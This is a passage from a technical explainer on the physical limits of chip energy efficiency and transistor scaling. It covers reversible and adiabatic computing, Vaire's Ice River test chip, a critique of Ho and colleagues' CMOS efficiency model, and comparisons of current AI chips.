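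In 1973, Bennett found a way to avoid erasing intermediate results, which Works in Progress compares to a hiker retracing his steps. The computer first runs the program forwards with reversible gates and keeps all the intermediate results. It then copies the answer into blank memory, which is also a reversible step. Finally, it runs the program backwards, which returns every intermediate result to its starting value without erasing it and leaves only the input and the answer. A program with a trillion steps and a million-bit answer might then need a million erasures instead of a trillion, and only when somebody eventually clears the answer.

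This roughly doubles the number of steps and can take a lot of memory. If each of the trillion steps leaves one extra bit, the computer must hold 125 gigabytes, nearly half the memory of a Rubin, until it runs backwards. Clearing the intermediate results in stages needs less memory but repeats more of the work.

Norton also has a serious objection to reversible computing. Heat makes everything at the molecular scale jitter, so a process that gives off no heat is as likely to drift backwards as forwards. By his calculation, it takes about 3 kT of energy to be 95 percent sure that a process has finished, which is more than the Landauer limit that reversible computing is supposed to avoid. A possible answer is that a single electrical wave could push a million gates forward together, so that the 3 kT is spread across all of them.

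### Saving energy with ordinary transistors

Reversible logic saves energy only if the circuit also switches gradually. A wire or transistor gate behaves like a capacitor with capacitance C. *Associative Memory For Reversible Programming and Charge Recovery* explains that a power supply delivers an energy of CV² when it suddenly applies a voltage V. Half of this energy reaches the capacitor, and the circuit's resistance R turns the other half into heat. The stored half also becomes heat when the capacitor discharges.

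Raising the voltage gradually avoids most of this loss. If charging takes a time t, much longer than the circuit's natural response time RC, the current is CV/t. A current I produces heat at the rate I²R, so the total loss is

(CV/t)² × R × t = (RC/t) × CV².

When t is 10RC, the loss is 0.1 CV² instead of 0.5 CV². Lowering the voltage equally slowly returns the stored energy to the supply. Engineers call this slow charging and discharging adiabatic switching. *RENESIS* (2026), which presents software for designing such circuits, describes the trade of speed for energy as "roughly one for one".

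The energy can be recovered only if the logic is reversible. To discharge a wire gently, the circuit must connect it to a supply at the same voltage, so it must still hold a record of whether the wire is at 0 or 1. Without that record, it sometimes connects two points at different voltages and causes a rush of current. Designers therefore never switch a transistor on while there is a voltage across it, or off while a current is flowing through it. *Quantum Foundations of Classical Reversible Computing* (2021) warns that breaking either rule even once can cause substantial losses.

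Slowing a circuit down saves energy only up to a point, because transistors leak a little current all the time and slower operations leave more time for leakage. If an operation taking time t loses a/t to switching and b × t to leakage, the total loss is smallest at t = √(a/b), where it equals 2√(ab). Potapov (2026), in *The Finite-Time Exergy Limit of Computation*, estimates the best clock speed for one projected AI chip at 2.36 gigahertz, but this number comes from a model with many assumptions and no measurements. Better transistors would leak less, which would change the best speed.

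Slower chips also raise the cost of hardware, because at a tenth of the speed, the same amount of computing takes ten times as many chips. A Rubin costs $3.57 an hour to own and operate, and only about 25 cents of that would be for electricity at an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Buying ten times as much hardware to save most of the 25 cents would make no sense unless reversible chips were much cheaper than a Rubin or the owner couldn't get more power at any reasonable price.

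### What the test chips have shown

About a dozen research programmes have made adiabatic test chips from ordinary CMOS transistors, according to *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026). Fully reversible computing of this kind goes back to a design that Younis and Knight published in 1993. *Reversible Computing with Fast, Fully Static, Fully Adiabatic CMOS* (2020) describes a faster successor, which still needs eight successive ticks per clock period. *Design of Reversible Computing Systems; Large Logic, Languages, and Circuits* (2023) reports measured savings of about a factor of five for one family of circuits and simulated savings of about a factor of ten for another.

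Losses in the power supply can cancel the energy saved in the logic. An adiabatic chip draws about as much power from its supply as an ordinary chip, but saves energy by returning some of it to the supply for reuse. The supply must therefore produce a smoothly rising and falling voltage while losing very little energy itself. The *SRC CSR white paper*, a research proposal led by Frank, calls these losses the "deal-killer" that had kept every earlier design from commercial use.

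Frank worked on reversible test systems at MIT in the 1990s and is now a senior scientist at Vaire Computing, a London start-up. Its first test chip, Ice River, has an on-chip resonator that works like a pendulum, passing energy to the logic and taking part of it back. In an August 2025 test, the chip used around 30 percent less energy than a regular chip for the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Frank told the magazine that it was the first chip to combine reversible logic with such a power supply on board.

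According to Vaire's figures in Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing*, an ordinary circuit at 500 megahertz would have used 1.77 times as much energy as Ice River for a simple bank of capacitors, and 1.41 times as much for an adder. Simulations had predicted a factor of two. The adder figure is a saving of 29 percent, which agrees with the 30 percent in Science News, but both come from Vaire, so they do not confirm each other. When Vaire said in May 2025 that its technology could halve the electricity needed for many computations, Kahn (2025) noted in Fortune that nobody had independently verified the results.

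The logic on Ice River was also very simple. Vaire's chief technology officer, Hannah Earley, told eeNews Europe that the company had put most of its effort into the resonator and limited the logic to adders and shift registers, which store bits and pass them along. The company plans to focus on the logic in a second chip. Erik DeBenedictis of the computing company Zettaflops told Science News that Vaire was "much closer" to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it, while Aatmesh Shrivastava of Northeastern University expected the technology to take a long time to become mainstream.

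Vaire's forecasts go far beyond its measurements. First Principles reports that the company plans a commercially competitive chip by 2027 or 2028, and mentions theoretical estimates that reversible chips could be up to 4,000 times as efficient as ordinary ones. According to Fanatical Futurist (2025), Vaire's own road map puts that gain 10 to 15 years away. In September 2026, t3n's *Chips mit recycelter Energie* (2026) described the company as having a promising component but still needing to build more demonstrators.

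A saving of 30 percent still leaves a chip far above the Landauer limit. Reilly and Lloyd estimate that an ordinary logic operation dissipates 10⁻¹⁶ joules, which is about 35,000 times the limit. Cutting that by 30 percent would leave it at about 24,000 times the limit. Ice River is therefore evidence that engineers can recover some of the energy that CMOS wastes. No one has tested whether a reversible machine can do useful work for less than kT ln 2 per operation, although no known law of physics forbids it.

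## How energy-efficient present chip technology can become

Ordinary CMOS chips do not recycle energy as Ice River does, so they can become more efficient only by using less energy in the first place. In 2023, Ho and colleagues estimated the limit of their efficiency. Their central estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J in FP4, about 200 times the efficiency of the H100, then NVIDIA's leading AI chip, when both are measured in the same number format. The estimate is uncertain by a factor of five in either direction, and the paper contains an arithmetic error, so its inputs are worth checking.

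### The model

The model adds the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging wires:

E = (Q × S) + (C × L × W × V²).

E is the energy per FLOP, so the efficiency in FLOP/J is 1/E. In the switching term, Q is the heat from one transistor switch and S is the number of switches per FLOP. In the wiring term, C is the capacitance per metre of wire, L is the average wire length, W is the number of wires the chip charges per FLOP, and V is the supply voltage. Charging and discharging a wire turns CV² of energy per metre into heat.

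Ho and colleagues assume 4-bit numbers, because fewer bits cost less energy and they want an upper limit on efficiency. They give each quantity a range:

| Quantity | Low end | High end | Geometric midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat per switch (Q) | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ J | 10⁻¹⁸ J | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ J |
| Switches per FLOP (S) | 30 | 3,000 | 300 |
| Capacitance per metre (C) | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ F | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ F | 6.3 × 10⁻¹¹ F |
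| Wire length (L) | 12.5 nm | 190 nm | 49 nm |
| Wires per FLOP (W) | 30 | 3,000 | 300 |
| Supply voltage (V) | 0.1 V | 0.6 V | 0.24 V |

The geometric midpoint of a range is the square root of the product of its two ends. It is above the low end by the same factor as it is below the high end, so it suits quantities that are uncertain by factors of ten.

### Energy for switching

Ho and colleagues estimate the heat per switch by multiplying the Landauer limit by 10 to 100 for reliability. They take the published range of about 7 to 145 kT and raise its upper end to 240 kT to be safe. The low end looks too low for a real processor, since a large chip needs an energy barrier of about 58 kT, or 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. But 58 kT is only 1.4 times the range's geometric midpoint, so using it would hardly change the central estimate.

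The number of switches comes from a published design for a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit whole numbers. It has 16 AND gates with 6 transistors each, 8 full adders (which add three bits) with 28 each, and 4 half adders (which add two) with 12 each. The total is 368 transistors, which Ho and colleagues round down to 300 because engineers can save some by designing the circuit as a whole. In a typical chip about a tenth of the transistors switch at each clock tick, so the low end is 30 switches. The high end comes from assuming that all 300 switch and that control circuits need ten times as many transistors as the multiplier itself.

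The low end again seems optimistic. Ten percent is typical for practical devices, and a multiplier that receives new numbers every tick probably switches a larger share of its transistors. The factor of ten for control circuits has better support. The H100 has 80 billion transistors, or about 148,000 for each FP16 operation it performs per clock tick. If a third of them serve FP16 arithmetic, each operation still uses about 49,000, roughly ten times the 4,800 that a bare 16-bit multiplier would need.

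### Energy for wiring

Shrinking a chip makes its transistors use less energy but does little to reduce the capacitance of its wires per unit length. On-chip wires have had about 2 picofarads per centimetre since at least 2007, and the 2022 industry roadmap that Ho and colleagues consulted projects no reduction for 15 years. Engineers could surround the wires with a better insulator, but that can cut the capacitance by a factor of four at most, and many of the candidate materials are too brittle for chip factories. Making the wires thinner raises their resistance and slows the signals, while spacing them further apart makes the signals travel further. The range therefore runs from today's capacitance down to a tenth of it, a larger reduction than anyone currently knows how to achieve.

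Ho and colleagues estimated wire length by calculating how much wire per transistor would account for the H100's power consumption. The result was about 240 nanometres, five times the gate pitch (the distance from one transistor gate to the next), and they assumed that this ratio will hold as transistors shrink. Their range runs from five times the width of a 2.5-nanometre transistor to five times the gate pitch that the roadmap expects in 2037.

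Ho and colleagues use a supply of 1 volt for the H100 in this calculation, but elsewhere they give the present level as roughly 0.7 volts. At 0.7 volts, the calculation gives a wire length of about 490 nanometres, ten times the gate pitch, which would double the wiring energy throughout the model. They also attribute all 700 watts to wires, including the power used to switch transistors. This overstates the length and partly offsets the voltage error. If wires were twice as long as the model assumes, its midpoint efficiency would fall by about a third.

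Voltage has the largest effect of all the quantities in the wiring term because the formula squares it. Robert Swanson and James Meindl worked out in 1972 that a CMOS circuit can switch with as little as

V = 2 ln 2 × kT/e ≈ 36 millivolts,

where e is the charge of an electron. (The formula that Ho and colleagues print lacks a logarithm and would give 104 millivolts, but they quote the right value.) A circuit at 36 millivolts would be very hard to use. At room temperature a conventional transistor needs at least 60 millivolts at its gate to change the current tenfold, a rule that engineers call the Boltzmann tyranny. With only 36 millivolts, a transistor that is on carries just four times the current of one that is off.

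More practical estimates of the supply voltage are higher. One group found that a 16-bit multiplier uses the least energy at about 0.2 volts, and another argued for at least 0.5 volts, with 0.2 to limit leakage and 0.3 to drive enough current. Ho and colleagues chose a range of 0.1 to 0.6 volts. The 60-millivolt rule limits the ratio of on-current to off-current to 46 at 0.1 volts, so the low end of that range is doubtful too. At the range's geometric midpoint of 0.24 volts, the ratio can be about 10,000.

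### Why the model leaves out leakage

With older transistors, leakage could have been a serious problem. A leakage current of ten billionths of an ampere per transistor at 0.65 volts would waste 520 watts in a chip with as many transistors as the H100, about three quarters of the H100's rated 700 watts. Forecasters in the early 2000s expected leakage to become the main use of power in chips.

It did not, largely because manufacturers moved to FinFETs, transistors whose channel is a raised fin with the gate wrapped around it, which lets the gate shut off the current much more completely. In one FinFET design that Ho and colleagues cite, 80 billion transistors would leak about a hundredth of a watt. For the best future FinFETs, running at 0.1 volts, they calculate a leakage of 4 to 24 millionths of a watt.

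In their comparison, switching and wiring would use a hundredth of a watt at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and 10¹⁶ FLOP/J, at least 400 times the leakage of those future transistors. Leakage matters only at the most optimistic end of the model, where wiring uses so little energy that the two are about equal. That end also assumes 0.1 volts, where the 60-millivolt rule makes it hardest to combine low leakage current with fast switching. Leaving out leakage is reasonable for the central estimate but makes the top of the range less believable.

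### From the ranges to a limit

At the geometric midpoints, switching uses 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per FLOP and wiring 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁷. The total of 1.07 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules corresponds to about 9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J. Ho and colleagues report roughly half that, 4.7 × 10¹⁵, because they instead ran a simulation that repeatedly picked a random value for each quantity, and took the geometric mean of the resulting efficiencies.

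Random variation lowers the mean efficiency because a FLOP uses a lot of energy if even one term is high, however low the others are. Suppose switching and wiring each use one unit of energy at the midpoint, for a total of 2. If each is instead equally likely to be ten times higher or ten times lower, the four possible totals are 20, 10.1, 10.1 and 0.2, and their geometric mean is 4.5.

With the ranges in the model, this effect lowers the mean to roughly 5 × 10¹⁵ if all the quantities vary independently. Ho and colleagues also allowed capacitance, wire length and voltage to be correlated, because a design that improves one may improve or worsen another. They did not know the strength or direction of these correlations, so the simulation drew both at random. This widens the spread of wiring energy and lowers the mean a little further.

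Ho and colleagues give the range of the wiring term as 1.5 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/J, but their inputs give 2.4 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/J. They multiplied by the voltage instead of its square, and repeated the resulting figures in their summary on Epoch AI's website. Their discussion of leakage uses the correct upper value of about 10¹⁹ FLOP/J.

The error does not seem to have affected the simulation. If it had, the midpoints would have given only 3.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J, and random variation can only lower that figure, so the reported mean of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J is possible only if the simulation squared the voltage. The central estimate is still valid, but anyone who takes the printed range as the best and worst cases will underestimate the best case by a factor of ten.

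Ho and colleagues convert the limit to FP16 to compare it with the H100. The number of steps needed to multiply two numbers digit by digit grows with the square of their length, so multiplying 16-bit numbers should take 16 times as much energy as multiplying 4-bit ones. Dividing by 16 gives a limit of 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/J. The H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 700 watts, or 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP/J, so the limit is 207 times its efficiency.

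The simulation has a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five. The room for improvement over the H100 is therefore about 40-fold to 1,000-fold, with perhaps a one-in-three chance that the true figure lies outside that range. This range reflects only uncertainty in the inputs, not the possibility that the model has the wrong form, for example because it counts mainly the short wires inside the arithmetic units and omits most of the energy used to fetch data from memory.

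### How close current chips are

NVIDIA has since replaced the H100 with the B200 and then Rubin. Google's main rival to these chips is Ironwood, its latest tensor processing unit (TPU), a type of chip designed for AI. According to The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two*, Ironwood reaches 4.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in FP8 and the B200 about 4.5 × 10¹⁵.

Ironwood's power consumption is less certain. The slides *Google TPUs Series* put it at about 600 watts, while XPU.pub reports that Ironwood needs about as much power as NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, which include the B200. A single AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). The comparison below uses 1,000 watts for the B200 and a range of 600 to 1,000 watts for Ironwood. For Rubin, it uses both NVIDIA's figure of 1,800 watts and the 2,300 watts that Tom's Hardware reported.

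| Chip | Format | Peak speed (10¹⁵ FLOP/s) | Power (watts) | Efficiency (10¹² FLOP/J) | Possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | FP16 | 0.99 | 700 | 1.4 | 207-fold |
| NVIDIA B200 | FP8 | 4.5 | about 1,000 | 4.5 | 260-fold |
| Google Ironwood | 16-bit | 2.31 | 600–1,000 | 2.3–3.9 | 75- to 130-fold |
| Google Ironwood | FP8 | 4.6 | 600–1,000 | 4.6–7.7 | 150- to 255-fold |
| NVIDIA Rubin | FP16 | 4 | 1,800–2,300 | 1.7–2.2 | 130- to 170-fold |
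| NVIDIA Rubin | FP8 | 17.5 | 1,800–2,300 | 7.6–9.7 | 120- to 155-fold |
| NVIDIA Rubin | FP4 | 35 | 1,800–2,300 | 15–19 | 240- to 310-fold |

The last column compares each chip with the central estimate of the limit in the same format: 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/J for 16 bits, 1.2 × 10¹⁵ for 8 and 4.7 × 10¹⁵ for 4. Rubin appears to have twice as much room for improvement in FP4 as in FP8 because the conversion between formats assumes that halving the number of bits cuts the energy to a quarter, while Rubin's speed only doubles. That doubling is in line with Epoch AI's rule of thumb that halving the precision roughly doubles a chip's throughput.

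The FP4 comparison is the most reliable because it needs no conversion. If energy at the limit also fell only in proportion to the number of bits, the FP16 limit would be four times higher and the H100 would be below it by a factor of about 830, so the factor of 207 is the more cautious figure.

If every input takes its most pessimistic value, the model's limit is about 2.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/J in FP4. That leaves almost no room for improvement, since Rubin already reaches 1.9 × 10¹³ based on NVIDIA's power figure. This combination is unlikely because it requires six separate quantities to all be as unfavorable as Ho and colleagues thought possible. Rubin's efficiency is also some evidence against it, because engineers achieved it while still running at about the same voltage as earlier chips.

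Chips use only part of a data centre's electricity. Epoch AI multiplies the rated power of AI chips by 2.5 to allow for servers, networking, cooling and other equipment, and *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) likewise puts the chips' share at less than half of a data centre's power. NVIDIA's plan for a 100-megawatt site allows 2.5 kilowatts per 1.8-kilowatt Rubin chip, a factor of only 1.4. Better cooling and servers could therefore cut energy use without any progress in chips, but by a factor of 2.5 at most.

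### How fast efficiency is improving

The long rise in computers' energy efficiency is known as Koomey's law, after the researcher Jonathan Koomey. Electronic Design's *Energy Efficiency of Computing* (2016) gives a doubling time of about 1.6 years from the mid-1940s to 2000, which raised efficiency by a factor of more than ten billion. Since then it has doubled about every 2.7 years, according to figures that Ho and colleagues cite. They estimate that efficiency has risen by a factor of roughly a quadrillion since ENIAC, an American computer of 1946.

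Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reports that the energy efficiency of AI chips doubles every two years. Epoch AI's 2026 overview also gives a rate of roughly 40 percent a year but a doubling time of 2.7 years. These two figures are inconsistent, because growth of 40 percent a year doubles efficiency in 2.1 years and a doubling time of 2.7 years means growth of 29 percent. The overview may have combined figures for different number formats, since Ho and colleagues give 2.7 years for GPUs in 32-bit arithmetic.

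In FP4, Rubin is a factor of 240 short of the central estimate of the limit, or about eight doublings of efficiency. If efficiency improves by 40 percent a year, chips would reach that estimate in 16 years, and at 29 percent in 21 years, which means some time between 2042 and 2048. If the limit is five times lower, they would reach it in 12 to 15 years, and if it is five times higher, in 21 to 28 years.

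These dates assume that progress continues at a steady rate until it suddenly stops, which is unlikely. NVIDIA's FP16 efficiency rose only from 1.4 to 2.2 × 10¹² FLOP/J in the four years from the H100 to Rubin, or 12 percent a year. FP8 efficiency rose 3.4-fold over the same period, or 36 percent a year, if the H100 is twice as fast in FP8 as in FP16. NVIDIA seems to have concentrated on the shorter formats that AI models increasingly use. Moving to shorter formats has itself saved much energy, but Epoch AI sees little or no room to go below 4 bits.

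In the model, lowering the voltage from today's 0.7 volts to the midpoint of 0.24 would cut the wiring energy about eightfold. Shortening the wires from 240 to 49 nanometres would cut it another fivefold, and reducing their capacitance to the midpoint would cut it about another threefold. Designers would have to get the remaining reduction by charging fewer wires per FLOP.

The industry roadmap projects much less improvement. It shows the voltage falling to 0.6 volts and the gate pitch shrinking from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037, with no change in capacitance per metre. According to the wiring formula, these changes would reduce the energy by a factor of only 1.7. If efficiency grew by 29 to 40 percent a year, it would rise 17- to 40-fold between 2026 and 2037. To keep up that pace, designers would need a further 10- to 24-fold gain from better circuits and layouts, such as chips with less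 control logic for each multiplier.

Sandia National Laboratories' *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (2023) accordingly describes conventional CMOS logic as "fast approaching practical limits". This need not contradict the estimate of a 200-fold improvement, because Ho and colleagues asked what CMOS could achieve if engineers overcame most of today's practical difficulties. The Sandia work promotes reversible computing as the alternative, so its researchers have some reason to stress how little ordinary CMOS can still improve. But judging by the roadmap, their view of the next decade seems more accurate than simply extending the 40 percent trend.

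### What the limit would allow

At the central estimate, the hypothetical system that performs 10²⁴ FLOP/s would need 3.4 gigawatts for its chips, instead of the 450 gigawatts it would draw on Rubin, which no country could supply today. The factor of five uncertainty in either direction gives a range of 0.7 to 17 gigawatts. The system would then be a very large industrial project, but of a recognisable kind. Ostrovsky mentions a Meta data centre whose first phase is due in early 2028 with 1.7 gigawatts, and puts the largest American power plant at around 7 gigawatts.

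Ho and colleagues calculate that if one training run could use as much energy as the whole world consumed in 2021, chips at the limit could perform about 10³⁵ FLOP in a year. That is roughly ten billion times the training compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. They conclude that CMOS is probably efficient enough for training runs far larger than today's if energy is the only concern.

The limit also sets a minimum price for computing. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys 36 million joules, enough for about 10²² FP16 operations at the limit. Even if hardware became almost free, a dollar would buy no more operations than this unless electricity became cheaper. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore cost at least $10,000 in electricity, compared with about $1.3 million on Rubin chips at peak efficiency.

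### The Landauer limit in operations per joule

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a research note on how far AI could improve itself, adopts the 200-fold estimate for CMOS and then examines how much more efficient chips could become if they approached the Landauer limit.

One joule is enough to erase about 3 × 10²⁰ bits. Forethought assumes that a FLOP takes in two 8-bit numbers and puts out one, so it loses 8 bits. Adding a little for intermediate steps brings the total to 10 erasures per FLOP, which gives a limit of 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/J. Today's chips perform about 10¹³ FLOP/J, which Rubin almost exactly matches in FP8. The limit is therefore about three million times higher, or 6.5 orders of magnitude.

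Ten erasures would be very few for an ordinary circuit. The 4-bit multiplier in the model of Ho and colleagues consists of 16 AND gates and 12 adders. If each full adder uses five two-input gates and each half adder uses two, the multiplier has 64 gates in total. An 8-bit version would have about four times as many, or roughly 250. Each calculation overwrites the gates' previous results, so the 8-bit circuit may erase up to about 250 bits per multiplication. Even if only a tenth of the gates changed their output each time, it would erase about 25 bits.

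Forethought presents its figure as the limit for computers that are not reversible. Yet a circuit can lose as few as 10 bits per FLOP only if it uses reversible computing to get rid of its intermediate results without erasing them. A machine that could do this could also lose far fewer than 10. AI models spend most of their time multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Multiplying two matrices with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns takes about two billion FLOPs, but the inputs contain only two million numbers. If the machine erased nothing except those inputs, it would lose less than a hundredth of a bit per FLOP.

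With 250 erasures, the Landauer limit for an 8-bit FLOP falls to 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/J, about five orders of magnitude above today's chips. If each erasure takes 35 kT for reliability, the limit falls again to 2.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/J, less than three and a half orders of magnitude above today's chips. The central CMOS estimate, converted to 8 bits, is 1.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J. Most of the apparent gap between Forethought's limit and the CMOS limit therefore arises because Forethought assumes fewer erasures and leaves out the energy needed for reliability. The remaining factor of about 23 covers wires, control circuits and the other overheads of a working chip.

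Forethought calls its work a rough research note and its figure of 10 erasures a ballpark estimate. Its total of 6.5 factors of ten is best read as a range of about three to six, and only machines that are at least partly reversible could reach the upper part of that range.

### Designs outside the model

Ho and colleagues' limit applies to digital chips that store information as electric charge, lose that charge's energy at each switch, and keep memory separate from logic. They chose this definition to match what people usually mean by present chip technology, and it excludes several kinds of machine that engineers are already working on.

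Some of these would reduce the energy used for wiring. Optical links send signals as light, so they do not have to charge a long wire for every bit, although converting between light and electricity also takes energy. In-memory computing does the arithmetic where the data is stored, which avoids much of the traffic. Ho and colleagues also left out wires made of carbon nanotubes and other engineered nanomaterials.

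Analogue computing would reduce the number of switches instead. An analogue chip can represent numbers as the strengths of electric currents and add two of them by joining their wires, while a digital chip needs a row of adders. The result is less exact because electrical noise changes it. This may matter less for AI than for most other uses, since AI models already work with 4-bit numbers.

New kinds of transistors could let chips run at a lower voltage. Bits&Chips' *Nanowire transistor escapes the Boltzmann tyranny* reports a device that gets past the 60-millivolt rule without major sacrifices in other respects. If a transistor needed only 30 millivolts to change its current tenfold, a chip could run at half the voltage with the same ratio between on and off currents, and its wires would use a quarter of the energy. Getting from a single working transistor to a processor with hundreds of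 billions of them would still take much more development.

The model does not apply to reversible chips such as Ice River, because they are not limited by the fixed energy per switch that it assumes. Anyone who argues that AGI is impossible because CMOS will stop improving has to assume both that none of these approaches will ever work on a large scale and that AGI needs more computing than CMOS could supply at its limit.

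## How small transistors can get

For decades, engineers improved chips mainly by making transistors smaller, because smaller transistors fit closer together and take less energy to switch. Silicon is made of atoms, so the shrinking has to end somewhere, and the names of current manufacturing processes suggest that it is nearly over. The newest chips of 2026 come from processes called "2 nm". Silicon's lattice cell, the repeating unit of its crystal, is 0.54 nanometres wide, so a part 2 nanometres long would be less than four cells across.

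### What "2 nm" means

A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology. Its name originally gave the length of the transistor's gate, but it no longer refers to the size of any part. Names and sizes stopped matching more than a decade ago, according to Electronics For You's *Apple A20 Pro Brings 2nm Process Technology To Phones* (2026).

Engineers instead describe a process by its real dimensions. Besides gate pitch, these include gate length, the distance current travels under the gate through the transistor's channel, and metal pitch, the distance from one wire to the next in the densest layer of wiring. Three companies make 2 nm-class chips: Intel, Samsung and Taiwan's TSMC, which also manufactures NVIDIA's GPUs.

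| Process | Volume production | Gate pitch | Metal pitch | Transistors per mm² (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC N2 | late 2025 | 48 nm | 26 nm | 313 million |
| Intel 18A | late 2025 | 50 nm | 32 nm | 238 million |
| Samsung SF2 | 2025 | 50 nm | 28 nm | 231 million (for the older SF3) |

The Intel dimensions come from a company paper that Tom's Hardware summarises in *Intel details 18A process technology* (2025). TSMC's paper on N2 omitted all pitches (Jones, *IEDM 2025*, 2025), so the N2 figures are outside estimates. The densities are estimates by TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart to study them, and appear in a news item reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation (2025). The best indication of gate length is a 2 nm-class test chip that IBM announced in 2021, which had gates 12 nanometres long, or 22 lattice cells.

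Designers arrange logic in rows of equal height, so the space a transistor needs depends on both the gate pitch and the row height, as Angstronomics' *The Truth of TSMC 5nm* explains. A column one gate pitch wide and one row high has room for two transistors. Some columns have to stay empty to separate neighbouring circuits, so a common rule of thumb is

density = 1.48 / (row height × gate pitch).

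A contributor to Daniel Nenni's forum thread *2nm Leaked Logic Density Comparison from X* used this rule to calculate densities of 237 million transistors per square millimetre for N2, whose rows are 130 nanometres high, and 185 million for Intel 18A, whose rows are 160 nanometres high. Both figures are more than a fifth below TechInsights' estimates, perhaps because TechInsights assumes denser layouts than anyone has yet used in a product.

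Density can rise even if the gate pitch stays the same. Intel has kept a pitch of 50 nanometres for its last three processes, and Wccftech's *Intel 18A-P Debuts Power Boost, Industry-First Dual Contact Transistor* gives the same figure for the next version. Intel claims that 18A is 30 percent denser than its predecessor, and reducing the row height from 210 to 160 nanometres is enough to explain the whole gain. TSMC's gate pitch has grown a little. It was 45 nanometres in its first 3 nm process, according to WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC N3, And Challenges Ahead* (2023).

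### Road maps and actual progress

Engineers once expected smaller dimensions by now. *Standard cell architectures for N2 node* (2020) assumed a gate pitch of 42 nanometres and a metal pitch of 16. The 2021 edition of the industry roadmap projected 45 and 20 nanometres for 2025, then 42 and 16 for 2027. The 2022 edition, which Ho and colleagues used for their energy estimates, projected a gate pitch of 38 nanometres in 2037. That edition also projected that basic dimensions would shrink more slowly and level off around 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*.

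If row height and gate pitch both shrank in the ratio of 48 to 38, transistor density would rise by a factor of 1.6 by 2037. When density doubled every two years, an increase that large took less than a year and a half.

The manufacturers' more recent plans include similarly modest gains in density. TSMC's N2 is about 15 percent denser than the process before it, and A16, scheduled for late 2026, adds another 7 to 10 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC begins quietly volume production of 2nm-class chips*. TSMC promises that A14, due in 2028, will have over 20 percent more logic density than N2.

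The Belgian research centre imec published a longer road map in 2022, with a new node every two years until 2036. The last node is called A2, for 2 angstroms, or 0.2 nanometres. This is less than half the width of a silicon lattice cell, so the name can't describe the size of a real part. To reach A2, imec counts on stacked transistors, new channel materials and better wiring as well as smaller dimensions.

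### How much space a transistor takes

The H100 has 80 billion transistors in 814 square millimetres, which gives each transistor 10,175 square nanometres, or a square about 100 nanometres wide. Ho and colleagues compare this width with the 48-nanometre gate pitch of a 3 nm process. They suggest that looser packing, or a different way of counting transistors, may explain the twofold difference.

A simpler explanation for much of the difference is that gate pitch measures distance in only one direction, and the rows are much taller than the gate pitch. The H100 also comes from an older TSMC process family, for which the forum contributor gives a gate pitch of 51 nanometres and a row height of 210. With two transistors per column, each would have 5,355 square nanometres, the area of a square about 73 nanometres wide. Empty columns, memory and the circuits that connect the chip to the outside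 take up the rest of the area.

Halving the spacing between transistors quadruples the number that fit. The H100's area would hold about 320 billion transistors spaced 50 nanometres apart, or 1.3 trillion spaced 25 nanometres apart. Rubin has 336 billion, but they are spread over two pieces of silicon, each about 858 square millimetres, the largest size that can be printed. If NVIDIA's count covers only these two pieces, Rubin's transistors are about 71 nanometres apart and twice as dense as the H100's.

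According to Markov, the spacing of atoms limits even radically new devices to one per nanometre. A single layer with that spacing in both directions would hold 10,000 times as many devices as the H100 has in the same area. Several other problems arise long before devices are packed that densely.

### Electrons that leak through barriers

A transistor that is switched off has an energy barrier in its channel, which should keep electrons from crossing. Quantum mechanics allows an electron to get through a barrier even when it lacks the energy to climb over it. Physicists call this tunnelling. For a barrier of height φ and width d, the probability is roughly

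exp(−2d√(2mφ)/ħ),

where m is the effective mass of the electron in the material. The width is in the exponent, so small reductions matter a great deal. For a barrier of 0.3 electronvolts and an effective mass of 0.19 times that of a free electron, both reasonable values for silicon, the probability is about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ at 10 nanometres, 5 × 10⁻⁶ at 5 nanometres and 7 × 10⁻⁴ at 3 nanometres.

Heat carries electrons over the same barrier with a probability of about 10⁻⁵ at room temperature. In this simple calculation, tunnelling becomes the larger leak when the channel is a little under 5 nanometres long. Published limits are similar. A 2023 article in Asterisk magazine cites an estimate of 4 to 5 nanometres for the shortest gate, based instead on the random switching that heat causes. Epoch AI lists a 2010 estimate of about 3 nanometres for silicon. These limits would allow gates two to four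 times shorter than IBM's 12-nanometre gates.

Electrons can also tunnel through the thin insulator between the gate and the channel. A 2000 study in Epoch AI's list put the minimum thickness of this layer at 1.3 nanometres, with 0.7 for a perfect layer of silicon dioxide and 0.6 for its roughness. Manufacturers avoided this limit by changing the material. The gate's influence depends on the insulator's dielectric constant divided by its thickness. Hafnium oxide has a constant about five times that of silicon dioxide, so a layer five times as thick gives the gate the same influence and leaks far less.

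A short channel causes trouble even without tunnelling. Current leaves the transistor at a terminal called the drain, and the drain's voltage lowers the barrier in the nearby part of the channel. The usual approximation for how far this effect reaches is

s = √(3 × channel thickness × insulator thickness / n),

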